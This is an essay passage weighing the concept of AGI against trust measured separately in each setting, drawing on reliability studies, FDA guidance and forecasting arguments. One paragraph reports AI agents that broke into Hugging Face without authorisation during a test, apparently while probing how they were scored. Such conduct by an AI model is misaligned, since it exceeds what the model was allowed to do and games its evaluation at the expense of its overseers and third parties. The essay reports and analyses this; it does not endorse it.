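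A better reason to prefer specialised tools is that they are easier to test. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Gebru and Torres's point that this is hard when makers advertise a system as able to learn and act in any environment. A hospital can list the scanners, patients and diseases that an X-ray reader will meet, but no one can write such a list for a system meant to do everything.

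### General intelligence and phlogiston

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argues that the term AGI refers to nothing. In a 2025 post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, she compares general intelligence to phlogiston and the aether. Chemists once thought burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and physicists thought light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Both groups later found theories that explained the same facts better. Vallor thinks the same has happened to general intelligence, because scientists now divide intelligence into separate capabilities that different beings have in different combinations. If she is right, researchers should study the capabilities that interest them rather than look for a general one.

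The 4gravitons blog agrees about the science, noting that computers differ in memory, speed, algorithms and data. But it argues that AGI still makes sense as a type of product, and compares it to a word processor. Processing words isn't a single ability, and people still earn a living by writing. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and the technology transformed office work once done by large numbers of specialised staff. In the same way, AGI would be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough that employers use it instead of hiring people. It wouldn't need to do all of them, or contain any such thing as general intelligence.

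This reply works against Vallor because phlogiston was supposed to explain something. Most definitions of AGI only state that a system can do many things, without explaining why. For example, a commentary in *Nature* that declared AGI had already arrived defines general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). Salvaggio objects that engineers build language models to produce the outward signs of thought, so it is circular to take those signs as proof of intelligence. This is a fair objection to claims about a machine's mind, but it matters much less to an employer, who cares whether the accounts are correct and not whether the system understood them.

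Vallor's argument does count against people who treat general intelligence as a quantity that engineers can keep increasing and that automatically brings more power. 4gravitons accepts this and warns against extrapolating the idea of general intelligence to every future machine. A weakness of the economic version is that it assumes the tasks come as a bundle, though 4gravitons thinks a decent number of them do. If AI's abilities stay as uneven as they are now, AI may replace people at one task after another for many years, without any single product marking the change.

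Yann LeCun and several co-authors argue that even human intelligence isn't general, because evolution specialised it and we can't see our own blind spots. Their example, in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, is that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis had already answered a similar argument by saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun and his co-authors reply that the brain can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible problems. But, as with Togelius's "everything", employers and governments care only about the tasks people do. They want to replace AGI with the idea of an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, but this is hardly less general than AGI.

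### AGI in digital governance

Milton Mueller, who works on internet governance at Georgia Tech, called AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes" in 2024. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he describes it as an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". He traces the fear of AGI to three mistaken beliefs: that a machine's intelligence can be general without limit; that a machine built by humans has goals of its own, including self-preservation; and that superior calculation brings power over physical resources and institutions. If these beliefs are wrong, a government that prepares to contain a runaway machine is preparing for something that can't happen, while it neglects the software, data and networks that people already use.

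Mueller's point about power resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what a system can do and what people let it do, and it has the same merits. His claim about unlimited generality is correct, but it doesn't apply to definitions that require only human breadth. He is also right that a machine needn't want anything the way an animal does, though events in 2026 suggest that this is less reassuring than it sounds.

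In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, it concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents did serious unauthorised damage without any sign of a wish to survive, so regulators who reject talk of machine desires still have to deal with AI systems that pursue a task in ways nobody approved. Regulators can do this without the concept of AGI, because rules on isolating tests and monitoring agents would apply to these systems whether or not anyone called them AGI.

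Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, shares Mueller's worry about language. He argues that terms suggesting rogue minds misdirect public concern and derail law-making. He describes a month in which safety fears "hijacked" the policy conversation, as he says they have about once a year since 2023, and lists the Hugging Face incident among the triggers. But this time the fears followed an actual break-in, so they are harder to blame on metaphors alone.

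AGI could pose a problem that needs governing even without an agreed definition. *The wicked nature of AGI* (2025) classes the governance of AGI as a "wicked problem", planning theorists' term for a problem, such as urban poverty, that nobody can state definitively. Governments deal with poverty anyway, but mostly through specific programmes, which is close to what Mueller and the other critics want for AI.

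### Who benefits from the term

In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender (2025) claim that people use the idea of AGI to get money and avoid accountability. They point to the January 2025 launch of Stargate, a programme of investment in American AI infrastructure, where the investor Masayoshi Son stood near President Trump and said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". They also say that promises of AGI helped to motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed but the Senate later removed. They advise anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social problems the speaker wants to cover up.

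The AI Now Institute explains how the term could distort priorities, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a technology will eventually solve almost everything, its future benefits outweigh any present harm, and objections about electricity or jobs look petty. Promoters of earlier technological fixes had to show how their product would solve the problem, but promoters of AGI can say the AGI will work that out. They can also set aside the faults of today's models, because AGI is by definition something better. The institute adds that AI specialists come to count as experts on everything, while nurses, for example, lose influence over how hospitals use AI.

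This explains why some people would exaggerate, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A drug company profits from its vaccine, but the vaccine may still work, so regulators look at the trial and not the company's motives. People who dismiss AGI can have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, plays the term down. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* quotes him as calling AGI milestones "kind of senseless at this point" and proposing to ask whether AI is "generating profitable tokens", the units of text that models produce. That test favors Nvidia's business. Academics would also gain if the field followed the advice to share computing power more evenly.

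The AI Now Institute argues that people who warn of extinction also advertise the technology by making it seem all-powerful. In a 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell mention the suspicion that companies stress extreme outcomes for their own benefit. But they add that it is reasonable to question whether a company gains from the idea that its product will end humanity. If promises and warnings both count as marketing, nothing that people in the industry say about AGI could count as evidence. It is safer to give such statements little weight and look at what the systems do.

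### Evidence of distortion

To show that AGI distorts priorities, critics would need evidence that the idea changed people's decisions. They often cite a survey of 475 researchers that accompanied the AAAI report. Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked about priorities, 77 per cent favoured AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent favoured pursuing AGI directly. Salvaggio concludes that policymakers have accepted a story that most researchers reject.

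The survey supports a narrower conclusion. A researcher could doubt that scaling would work and still expect AGI soon from some new method, so the 76 per cent aren't necessarily saying that AGI is far off. The question about priorities contrasts two things that a laboratory would claim to be doing together. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67 per cent of respondents were academics and 53 per cent were in North America, so the sample leans towards one part of the field. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer. Only 36 per cent answered the questions for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 per cent those on AI with a physical body, so the figures on AGI may also come from well under 475 people. Respondents gave their answers before spring 2025, when models were much weaker.

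In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked a larger group an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI, and reported the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Only 3 per cent named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, while about 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. They conclude that public debate gives extreme scenarios too much prominence. However, the 4,260 respondents were only about 4 per cent of the people invited, and asking for someone's greatest worry doesn't measure how seriously they take other risks. The survey doesn't strongly support the critics of AGI either, because only 5 per cent of respondents named hype.

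Both surveys show a gap between what researchers say matters and what companies and politicians talk about, but neither shows that the idea of AGI caused the gap or changed any budget.

Policy documents show that the idea of AGI reaches people in power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol on the security implications of increasingly capable AI, "including the prospect of" AGI. But the forum distorted priorities only if it displaced something more valuable, and nobody knows what the participants would otherwise have discussed.

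It is just as hard to tell how much spending on AI depends on a belief in AGI. In a 2025 lecture reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus said that society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close. Some investors surely are making that bet, but others may be paying for products that already sell. Greg Brockman of OpenAI says in the same article that new models went from doing about 20 per cent of a user's tasks to about 80 per cent. Separating the two motives would require knowing how much investors would have spent if they expected AI to improve but never to become general.

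An American example from the 1980s suggests that the term "AGI" is not itself what distorts priorities. The AI Now Institute recalls that the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised broad advances in AI and was driven partly by fear of Japan. The initiative failed on its own terms, before "AGI" was in use. The American government now prefers another term but still describes a race with one prize. Sinha reports that in September 2026 President Trump urged the United Nations to speak of "super intelligence" and told it that whoever wins super intelligence "wins". Governments are therefore unlikely to escape any distortion the idea of such a race causes just by dropping the term "AGI".

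## The case for measuring trust in each setting

Dropping the word "AGI" would help decision-makers only if they had a better question to ask. Supporters of domain-specific trust measures suggest asking what people can rely on a system to do, for whom, with what supervision, and with what consequences when it makes a mistake. The hospital might ask whether it can rely on the system to report on routine chest X-rays of adults from its own scanners, if a radiologist checks one report in ten and a missed tumour could shorten a patient's life by years. The board can collect evidence on that, and may find that the system is reliable enough for adults but not for children.

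People can use this approach without agreeing on what intelligence is. A radiologist who thinks a system is AGI and a colleague who thinks it is just autocomplete can look at the same six months of its reports and agree on what to let it do. The approach also isn't biased towards caution, because a narrow program that nobody would call AGI can work unsupervised if its record in the setting is good enough. A very general system needs the same record.

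### From autopilots to trust profiles

The idea is much older than chatbots. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with machines, gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots trusted an autopilot so completely that they didn't take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. But some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call over-reliance "misuse" and the rejection of useful automation "disuse".

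Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, since someone can trust a machine but not have time to switch it on. They call trust well calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. Trust has good resolution if large differences in capability lead to large differences in trust, and functional specificity if people trust the machine's separate functions to different degrees.

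A hospital board that trusts a system because it is AGI has only two levels of trust, one for AGI and one for everything else, so its trust has poor resolution. Its trust also has no functional specificity, because the label covers every function at once. If the system's abilities are jagged, the board will trust it too much with some tasks, which leads to misuse, and too little with others, which leads to disuse.

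Measurement can't replace trust altogether. Lee and See point out that people fall back on trust when a machine is too complex to understand fully and when no procedure covers the situation. Both conditions fit current AI rather well. A record of a system's performance gives people a better basis for trust, but someone still has to decide how far the record applies to the next patient.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, bring similar ideas to AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions as well as answering questions. They borrow methods from psychological testing and propose a profile for each system, which they call a Machine Mindprint. It has eight dimensions:

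- calibration, or whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy;
- source integrity, or whether it keeps evidence apart from its own inferences and inventions;
- suggestibility resistance, or whether it sticks to the truth when a user pushes back;
- context stability, or whether it keeps to earlier facts and commitments, and describes its own abilities consistently;
- expressive alignment, or whether its tone suits the person without manipulating them;
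- tool integrity, or whether it uses tools correctly and reports honestly what they returned;
- drift monitoring, or whether the other dimensions stay stable after updates;
- distributional grounding, or whether its output has the statistical patterns of well-supported text.

The list is a little untidy because it mixes properties of the system with drift monitoring, which is something people do. But how Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin use the profile matters more than the exact list. They tie each profile to a version of the system, a date and a kind of work, and they weight the dimensions differently for medicine, law or teaching. The same agent might be acceptable for low-risk brainstorming, marginal for reviewing scientific literature and unacceptable for deciding unsupervised which patients need urgent care. An institution would use the profile to decide whether to approve, supervise,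 restrict or decline the system.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin reject a single universal trust score as too crude. Suppose one system never invents a source but gives in whenever a user insists, and another stands firm but invents sources. If both have the same average score, a law firm and a tutoring company can't use it to choose between them. A profile of a system's trustworthiness doesn't cover individual outputs either, because a system that is trustworthy in general can still be wrong about a particular patient. They therefore want a second check on each output before it leads to an action.

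They also use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate two causes of error. Sensitivity is how well a system can tell a tumour from a harmless shadow. The criterion is how much evidence it needs before it reports a tumour. If a system misses tumours because its criterion is too strict, the vendor may be able to loosen it, though this would also produce more false alarms. If its sensitivity is poor, the hospital needs a better system. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin say that chatbots make things up for the same two reasons: they may lack the knowledge, or they may answer too readily without it.

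This is still mostly a plan for a measure. Both authors work for a company, Evolutionairy AI, and they say the immediate task is still to develop protocols good enough for others to test and criticise. Better evidence that people can measure such things comes from a group at Princeton.

### What there is to measure

Two systems with the same error rate can deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose two systems each read 90 out of 100 X-rays correctly. One always fails on the same ten, all from patients with pacemakers, so the hospital can send those to a radiologist. The other fails on a different ten each time, so nobody knows which reports to check.

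Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They used the ways engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power and car-making to develop twelve measures for AI agents. The measures fall into four groups, which the table lists after the error rate.

| What to measure | How Rabanser and colleagues test it | What the hospital would look for |
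|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Count the tasks the agent fails | How many reports are wrong |
| Consistency | Repeat each task and compare the results, steps and costs | The same report for the same image every time |
| Robustness | Reword instructions, change data formats and make tools fail | Equally good reports on images from the old scanners |
| Predictability | Ask how confident the agent is, then check whether it was right | Few mistakes in the reports it calls certain |
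| Safety | Look for broken rules and grade the harm | Missed tumours counted separately from spelling mistakes |

The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all the tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds in three of the five scores 0.04. An agent that fails every run also scores 1. That is reasonable for a measure of consistency, but it means that readers should check the error rate too.

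A system's stated confidence should be measured for both calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 80 per cent. But if a system is right nine times in ten and gives every report 90 per cent confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, yet a radiologist can't use its confidence to decide which reports to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

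To score safety, they multiply the chance that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the harm, counting low severity as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. They average the other three groups into an overall reliability score but leave safety out, because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would otherwise get a good average.

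Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service worker and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers ran each task five times and tried five rewordings of it. They made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious its errors were.

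Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. They handled broken tools well but reworded instructions much less well, although one might expect the reverse from language models. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

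Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they succeeded. They also broke fewer rules, although charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it will get right from those it will get wrong, improved on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA.

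These findings come from two sets of tasks, each run with a single software set-up, and an AI judge can make mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had already argued that AI will spread slowly and that AGI isn't a useful milestone, and the results support those views. They reduced the risk of bias by choosing the measures before running the experiments. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and companies have since released stronger ones.

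A system that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so one objection is that systems will become reliable as they become more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect system but reply that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that accuracy would have to reach between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent before unpredictable errors stopped mattering in high-stakes work without supervision. They admit that reliability would reach 100 per cent in about three years if it kept improving in a straight line, but they doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be as hard as going from 90 to 99. People who buy a system now don't need to take a side on this guess about future progress.

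### When the hospital can stop checking

To use these measurements, the hospital needs to know how good is good enough. A simple calculation gives an answer. Suppose the system gets a share p of its reports wrong. A radiologist's check costs r and catches a share d of the errors, and each error that gets through costs L. On average, checking a report saves p × d × L. The check is a waste of money if it saves less than it costs, so the hospital should skip it when

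p < r / (d × L).

If a check costs $20 and catches 90 per cent of errors, the limit depends on what an error costs.

| Cost of an error | Skip the check if the error rate is below | A system with a 1 per cent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 11% | Skip the check |
| $2,000 | 1.1% | Skip the check, but only just |
| $200,000 | 0.011% | Check every report |

The first row might be a letter that sends a patient to the wrong room, the second an unnecessary repeat scan and the third a missed tumour. With a 1 per cent error rate, each check saves an average of $18 in the second case, slightly less than the check costs, and $1,800 in the third. The same system with the same error rate is good enough to work alone on the first two jobs but far from good enough for the third. The board could not have learned this from any definition of AGI, because the answer depends on the cost of checking and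 the cost of mistakes as well as on the system.

The rule covers only whether to check the system's work, but the hospital also has to decide whether to use the system at all. In the tumour example, checking would still let through one error per thousand reports, at an average cost of $200 a report. The hospital should compare that with what radiologists miss when they work alone.

The share of errors that a check catches can also change. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct reports may stop looking closely, a form of over-reliance that Lee and See describe. If checks catch only 30 per cent of errors, the limit for a $2,000 error rises from 1.1 to 3.3 per cent. The limit rises because the checks are less useful, not because the system is safer, so the hospital should try to improve the checks before it concludes that it can do without them.

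The hospital must also choose whose losses to count. If it counts only what it might pay in compensation, it will treat a missed tumour as a far smaller loss than the patient would. The proposal includes the question "for whom?" because the calculation, though easy, can't determine whose losses should count.

Good discrimination can give the hospital an option between checking every report and checking none. Suppose 1,000 reports contain ten errors, and the system marks 100 reports as doubtful, including nine of the ten with errors. The error rate is then 9 per cent among the marked reports and about 0.11 per cent among the rest. If an error costs $2,000, the hospital should check only the marked reports, which is much better than checking all or none. If an error costs $200,000, it still has to check them all. The lack of progress in discrimination on open-ended tasks therefore prevents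 people from focusing their attention where it is needed most.

### Longer tasks

Small error rates add up over a longer job, and this can reverse the decision about checking. If each step of the twenty-step procedure mentioned earlier succeeds 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the whole procedure fails about 18 per cent of the time. Suppose a $20 check of the finished work still catches 90 per cent of failures. For a single step with a 1 per cent error rate, the hospital could skip the check even if a mistake cost $2,000. For the whole procedure, it should check the work even if a failure costs only $200. To complete all twenty steps 99 per cent of the time, the system would have to get each step right about 99.95 per cent of the time.

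Real errors aren't independent. A system that caught and fixed half of its errors would complete the procedure about 90 per cent of the time. But *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in power grids, vehicles and similar systems, warns that errors can accumulate as an agent repeatedly acts and updates its plans, and that some of its actions may be irreversible. Success on twenty steps tested separately is therefore weak evidence that a system can complete a twenty-step job, so the hospital should test the whole job.

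METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. It calls this the system's time horizon and expresses it as the time a skilled person would need for the task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. This is impressive, but the system still fails half the time on tasks at its 50 per cent horizon.

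The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. If a system had a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, its chance of completing a task of t hours would be 0.5 to the power t/16. Its 80 per cent horizon would be about five hours and its 99 per cent horizon about 14 minutes. These figures are illustrations, not METR's measurements, since systems don't fail at a constant rate. They show how the same system could seem ready to replace a worker for two working days or for only 14 minutes, depending on how often it has to succeed.

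The cost of mistakes determines which horizon to use. Suppose it costs $500 to review a long piece of work and the review catches 90 per cent of failures. At the 50 per cent horizon, skipping the review makes sense only if a failure costs less than about $1,100. At the 80 per cent horizon, the figure rises to about $2,800. A programmer who can discard a bad draft may accept a 50 per cent success rate, but even 80 per cent is far too low for an agent that pays a company's suppliers without supervision.

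### How FDA would judge a model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has described in some detail how a regulator could judge AI for one purpose at a time. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. It centers on a model's context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering a particular question. FDA defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, and says companies must establish that trust by collecting evidence.

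The framework has seven steps. Suppose a company wants AI to help sort reports of side effects from a drug already on sale.

1. It defines the question, such as which reports describe reactions serious enough for a doctor to read at once.
2. It defines the context of use. Perhaps the model reads every report in English, staff read the ones it marks as serious that day, and they read the rest within a month.
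3. It assesses the risk of using the model in this way.
4. It plans how to establish the model's credibility, which includes describing the model, its data, its training and how the company will evaluate it.
5. It carries out the plan.
6. It documents the results and explains any departures from the plan.
7. It decides whether the model is adequate for this context of use.

The risk in the third step depends partly on how much the model influences the decision, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide. In the example, a serious report that the model overlooks could wait a month. If staff read every report the same day and used the model only to choose the order, the same mistake would matter much less. The company would then need less evidence for the same model, because the FDA wants the strictness of the assessment to match the risk. If the model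 proved inadequate for the first arrangement, the company could switch to the second, though IntuitionLabs notes that changes in oversight can require a new risk assessment.

No step in this process requires knowing whether the model is generally intelligent. FDA adapted the first three steps from an engineering standard for physics-based computer models of medical devices, so the approach wasn't designed around AI. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the framework as one for both companies and FDA to use, which should help them argue about the same evidence. FDA's principles for AI in drug development, published with both American and European medicines in mind, also call for a clear context of use and for checks in proportion to risk.

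The framework is still a draft, which FDA labels "Not for implementation", and its recommendations wouldn't bind companies even in a final version. It is therefore good evidence that a regulator can write down a procedure for judging trust in one setting, but no evidence that the procedure prevents harm. It leaves out drug discovery, as well as office work that doesn't affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of studies. It also wouldn't cover the hospital's X-ray reader, since FDA has separate guidance for medical devices.

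### Cost, boundaries and updates

The most obvious objection to measuring trust in each setting is that it takes too much work. A hospital may want to use AI for X-rays, letters, appointments and billing, and each would need its own test. Good tests are also hard to make. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24. On the full set, many models looked more overconfident than they were, because a confident, correct agent seems overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

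Supporters can reply that not measuring also costs money. If the hospital produces 20,000 reports a year and each check costs $20, checking them all costs $400,000 a year. A trial in which radiologists check 2,000 reports costs $40,000, about as much as five weeks of full checking. If errors cost little, the trial could soon pay for itself. If an error costs $200,000, the trial is far too small to show that errors are rarer than one in 9,000, so the hospital would have to keep checking. For something like appointment letters, a few days of spot checks may be enough.

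Institutions can also share some of the testing. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin suggest reusable sets of tests that people can combine differently for each kind of work. A small clinic could then rely on a regulator or a group of hospitals for most of the evidence and run a short trial on its own patients. It shouldn't skip the trial, because Rabanser and colleagues advise anyone deploying an agent to build tests around their own context and data. Testing will still burden small institutions more than large ones, and some will end up trusting the vendor or doing without the system.

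The second difficulty is deciding where one setting ends and another begins. If "reading chest X-rays" counts as a single setting, a good average can hide very poor results for children. If every combination of scanner, age group and disease counts separately, a hospital may have too few cases to measure many of them. A vendor could also look at the results first and then define the setting to include only the cases where its system did well.

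A sensible rule is to draw a boundary between settings wherever the error rate or the consequences of errors change enough to alter the decision. Adults and children should be separate settings if the hospital would check one group's reports and not the other's. Under FDA's steps, a company has to state the context of use and plan the evaluation before it reports any results, which makes it harder to cheat. Engineers who work on self-driving vehicles similarly define the conditions in which a vehicle can operate, and Al-Refai and colleagues add that the system should detect when it has left those conditions and fall back on something safe. For the hospital, this could mean sending any image from an unfamiliar scanner straight to a radiologist.

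Trust can be measured separately in each setting using shared methods. Al-Refai and colleagues compared power systems, vehicles, large-scale computing and communication networks, and concluded that all four face the same problem under different names. They want a shared framework with graded certificates, like those in aviation, which would spare each industry from inventing its own methods. The boundaries between settings will be harder to maintain for a general assistant, because staff will soon use it for jobs that nobody listed. Some failures may also spread from one setting to another.

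Rapid updates cause the most trouble. If the hospital spends six months checking reports, the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a system's behaviour can change even if its public name stays the same. An update might make the system make up less information but refuse more requests, or make it warmer but more inclined to agree with whatever the user believes.

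They propose giving each profile an expiry date and repeating the tests after every significant change. To make this practical, the hospital can keep a collection of old X-rays with known outcomes and run each new version on them before using it, which takes far less than six months. It should keep the collection private, so that the vendor can't train the system on it, and add new cases regularly, because scanners and patients change too. It could also require in its contract a fixed version of the model and advance notice of any change.

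Old images can't show how radiologists will react to a new version, or whether its mistakes will be harder to spot, so the hospital would need to do more checks for a while after each update. Trust would then always lag somewhat behind the newest model, and if models keep improving, patients will sometimes wait a few months for a better system. The hospital can estimate that loss and weigh it against the harm a worse update would cause. It couldn't make that comparison if it knew only that the new version was AGI.

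## The case for keeping AGI as a guide to long-range planning

People can't test how far to trust a system that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the hospital board has settled what its X-ray reader may do this year and now has to decide how many future radiologists to help train. A student who enters medical school this autumn won't be a radiologist until the second half of the 2030s, so the board has to choose a number before anyone can test the AI of that period.

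People who want to keep the concept of AGI don't claim it is precise, but they think it is useful for long-range planning. In their view, someone who expects machines to be able to do most of what people do within the next few decades should plan differently from someone who expects only better software for reading X-rays. Test results from today's systems can't settle which outcome to expect.

### Useful vagueness

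Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, defends the concept of AGI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers who see the mountain from below rope themselves together for the cloud, where they won't see far, and take cameras for the view above it. The haze thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered the cloud, but the rope was still a good idea.

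"Recession" works in much the same way. The committee of economists that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. A firm that cut its borrowing in the spring of 2008 didn't need that ruling, and its caution would have been just as sensible if the committee had dated the start to a different month.

But the comparison makes AGI look more useful for planning than it is. People planning for a recession can study earlier ones, and economists broadly agree on which figures to watch, such as output and employment, even when they disagree about the cut-off. Nobody has lived through the arrival of AGI. And unlike the hikers, who could all use the same rope, people who use the word "AGI" may need different precautions.

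Ord concedes that concepts like AGI become "markedly less useful when you get close to them", and says that by early 2026 things were already "a bit misty". He and Toner both think the word worked well when AGI was further off, so they disagree less than it seems. Ord adds that the changes that matter most to planners are still some way off, and he uses another term for those.

### Transformative AI

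That term is "transformative AI", which describes AI by its effects rather than its likeness to a person. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, made it the forecasting target of a long draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and she discusses the report in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). Ord uses the term for AI capable enough to change civilisation. His three examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the speed of technological progress.

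He chose this threshold because it works as a deadline. Most plans need to produce results before the world changes that much. In particular, researchers need to know by then how to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

In the discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that Ord's three examples are as vague as AGI and could happen at different times. Nobody knows how to check whether AI "could" take over, or whether people are permanently unemployable or just unemployed. Ord conceded both points but said he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. Forecasters have tried "able to replace 99 per cent of current fully remote jobs". Planners who use the date when AI meets that definition still have to guess how it relates to their deadline. The date also depends heavily on the last few jobs, which people might keep because someone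 must be legally responsible. Those jobs have no bearing on whether AI could take over.

Ord is right that the easiest thing to measure may not be the best thing to forecast. But his reply works only for people planning for the same deadline as he is. An AI company's safety team cares about his first example, and a labour ministry cares about his second. If the two happened ten years apart, a single date for transformative AI would mislead one of them.

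### When breadth itself matters

Another argument for keeping the concept of AGI is that some effects appear only when one technology can do nearly everything, so people who test it one setting at a time will miss them.

Employment is the main example. In 1900 about four in ten American workers worked on farms, and today fewer than two in a hundred do. Tractors took over much of the farm work but couldn't run a shop or keep accounts, so people moved to jobs like those. A machine that could learn new jobs as readily as people do could take those jobs too, along with any new ones that economic growth created.

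Suppose AI can do an hour of a clerk's work for $3. An employer who doesn't mind whether a person or a machine does it won't pay a clerk much more than that. If the AI can do only clerical work, the clerk can become a gardener for $18 an hour. If AI and robots can also do the gardening, the driving and the cooking for $3 an hour, the same limit applies to the clerk's pay in those jobs too. A trial of the AI in clerical work would give the same result in both cases.

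Economists reasonably reply that computing power may stay scarce. Its owners would then use it where AI's advantage is greatest and leave other work to people, even if AI could do that work better. This would keep people employed only while the scarcity lasts, and not necessarily at the wages they are used to.

AI isn't close to meeting OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. Todd says in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers would have to prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, which they clearly don't. Some jobs may also stay with people because customers want a person or the law requires one.

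Breadth also matters when an outcome depends on a system's weakest ability. If AI can do 99 of the 100 jobs that keep power stations and chip factories running, it still needs people until it can do the last one. High scores on the other 99 are no guide to when that will happen.

A government could track much of AI's progress without the word AGI. It could list the fifty largest occupations and count those in which employers already prefer AI, using separate evidence for each. A rise from five to thirty would be a clear warning. But the idea of a general system prompts someone to add up the results in the first place, and to ask what happens as the count approaches fifty.

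### A name for a change that nobody can measure yet

Institutions also need a name for the change they are preparing for. A finance ministry can't easily set up a team to plan for "AI beyond what current tests measure", and those tests keep becoming too easy for new systems.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* gives the example of GDPval, a test OpenAI built with hundreds of experts from realistic tasks across the American economy. It should have been as good as any test at giving early warning of job losses. GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon after the test's release, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. A ministry that had planned to prepare for mass unemployment once a model matched experts on GDPval would have had a false alarm.

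The term AGI is hard to give up. In *AGI considered harmful*, Milan finds it odd that everyone now calls AGI badly specified but still discusses AGI timelines (forecasts of when it will arrive). When a reader teased Toner for using the term in an article that rejected it, she replied that she had used it only when quoting, but that "it's hard to get away from the term completely".

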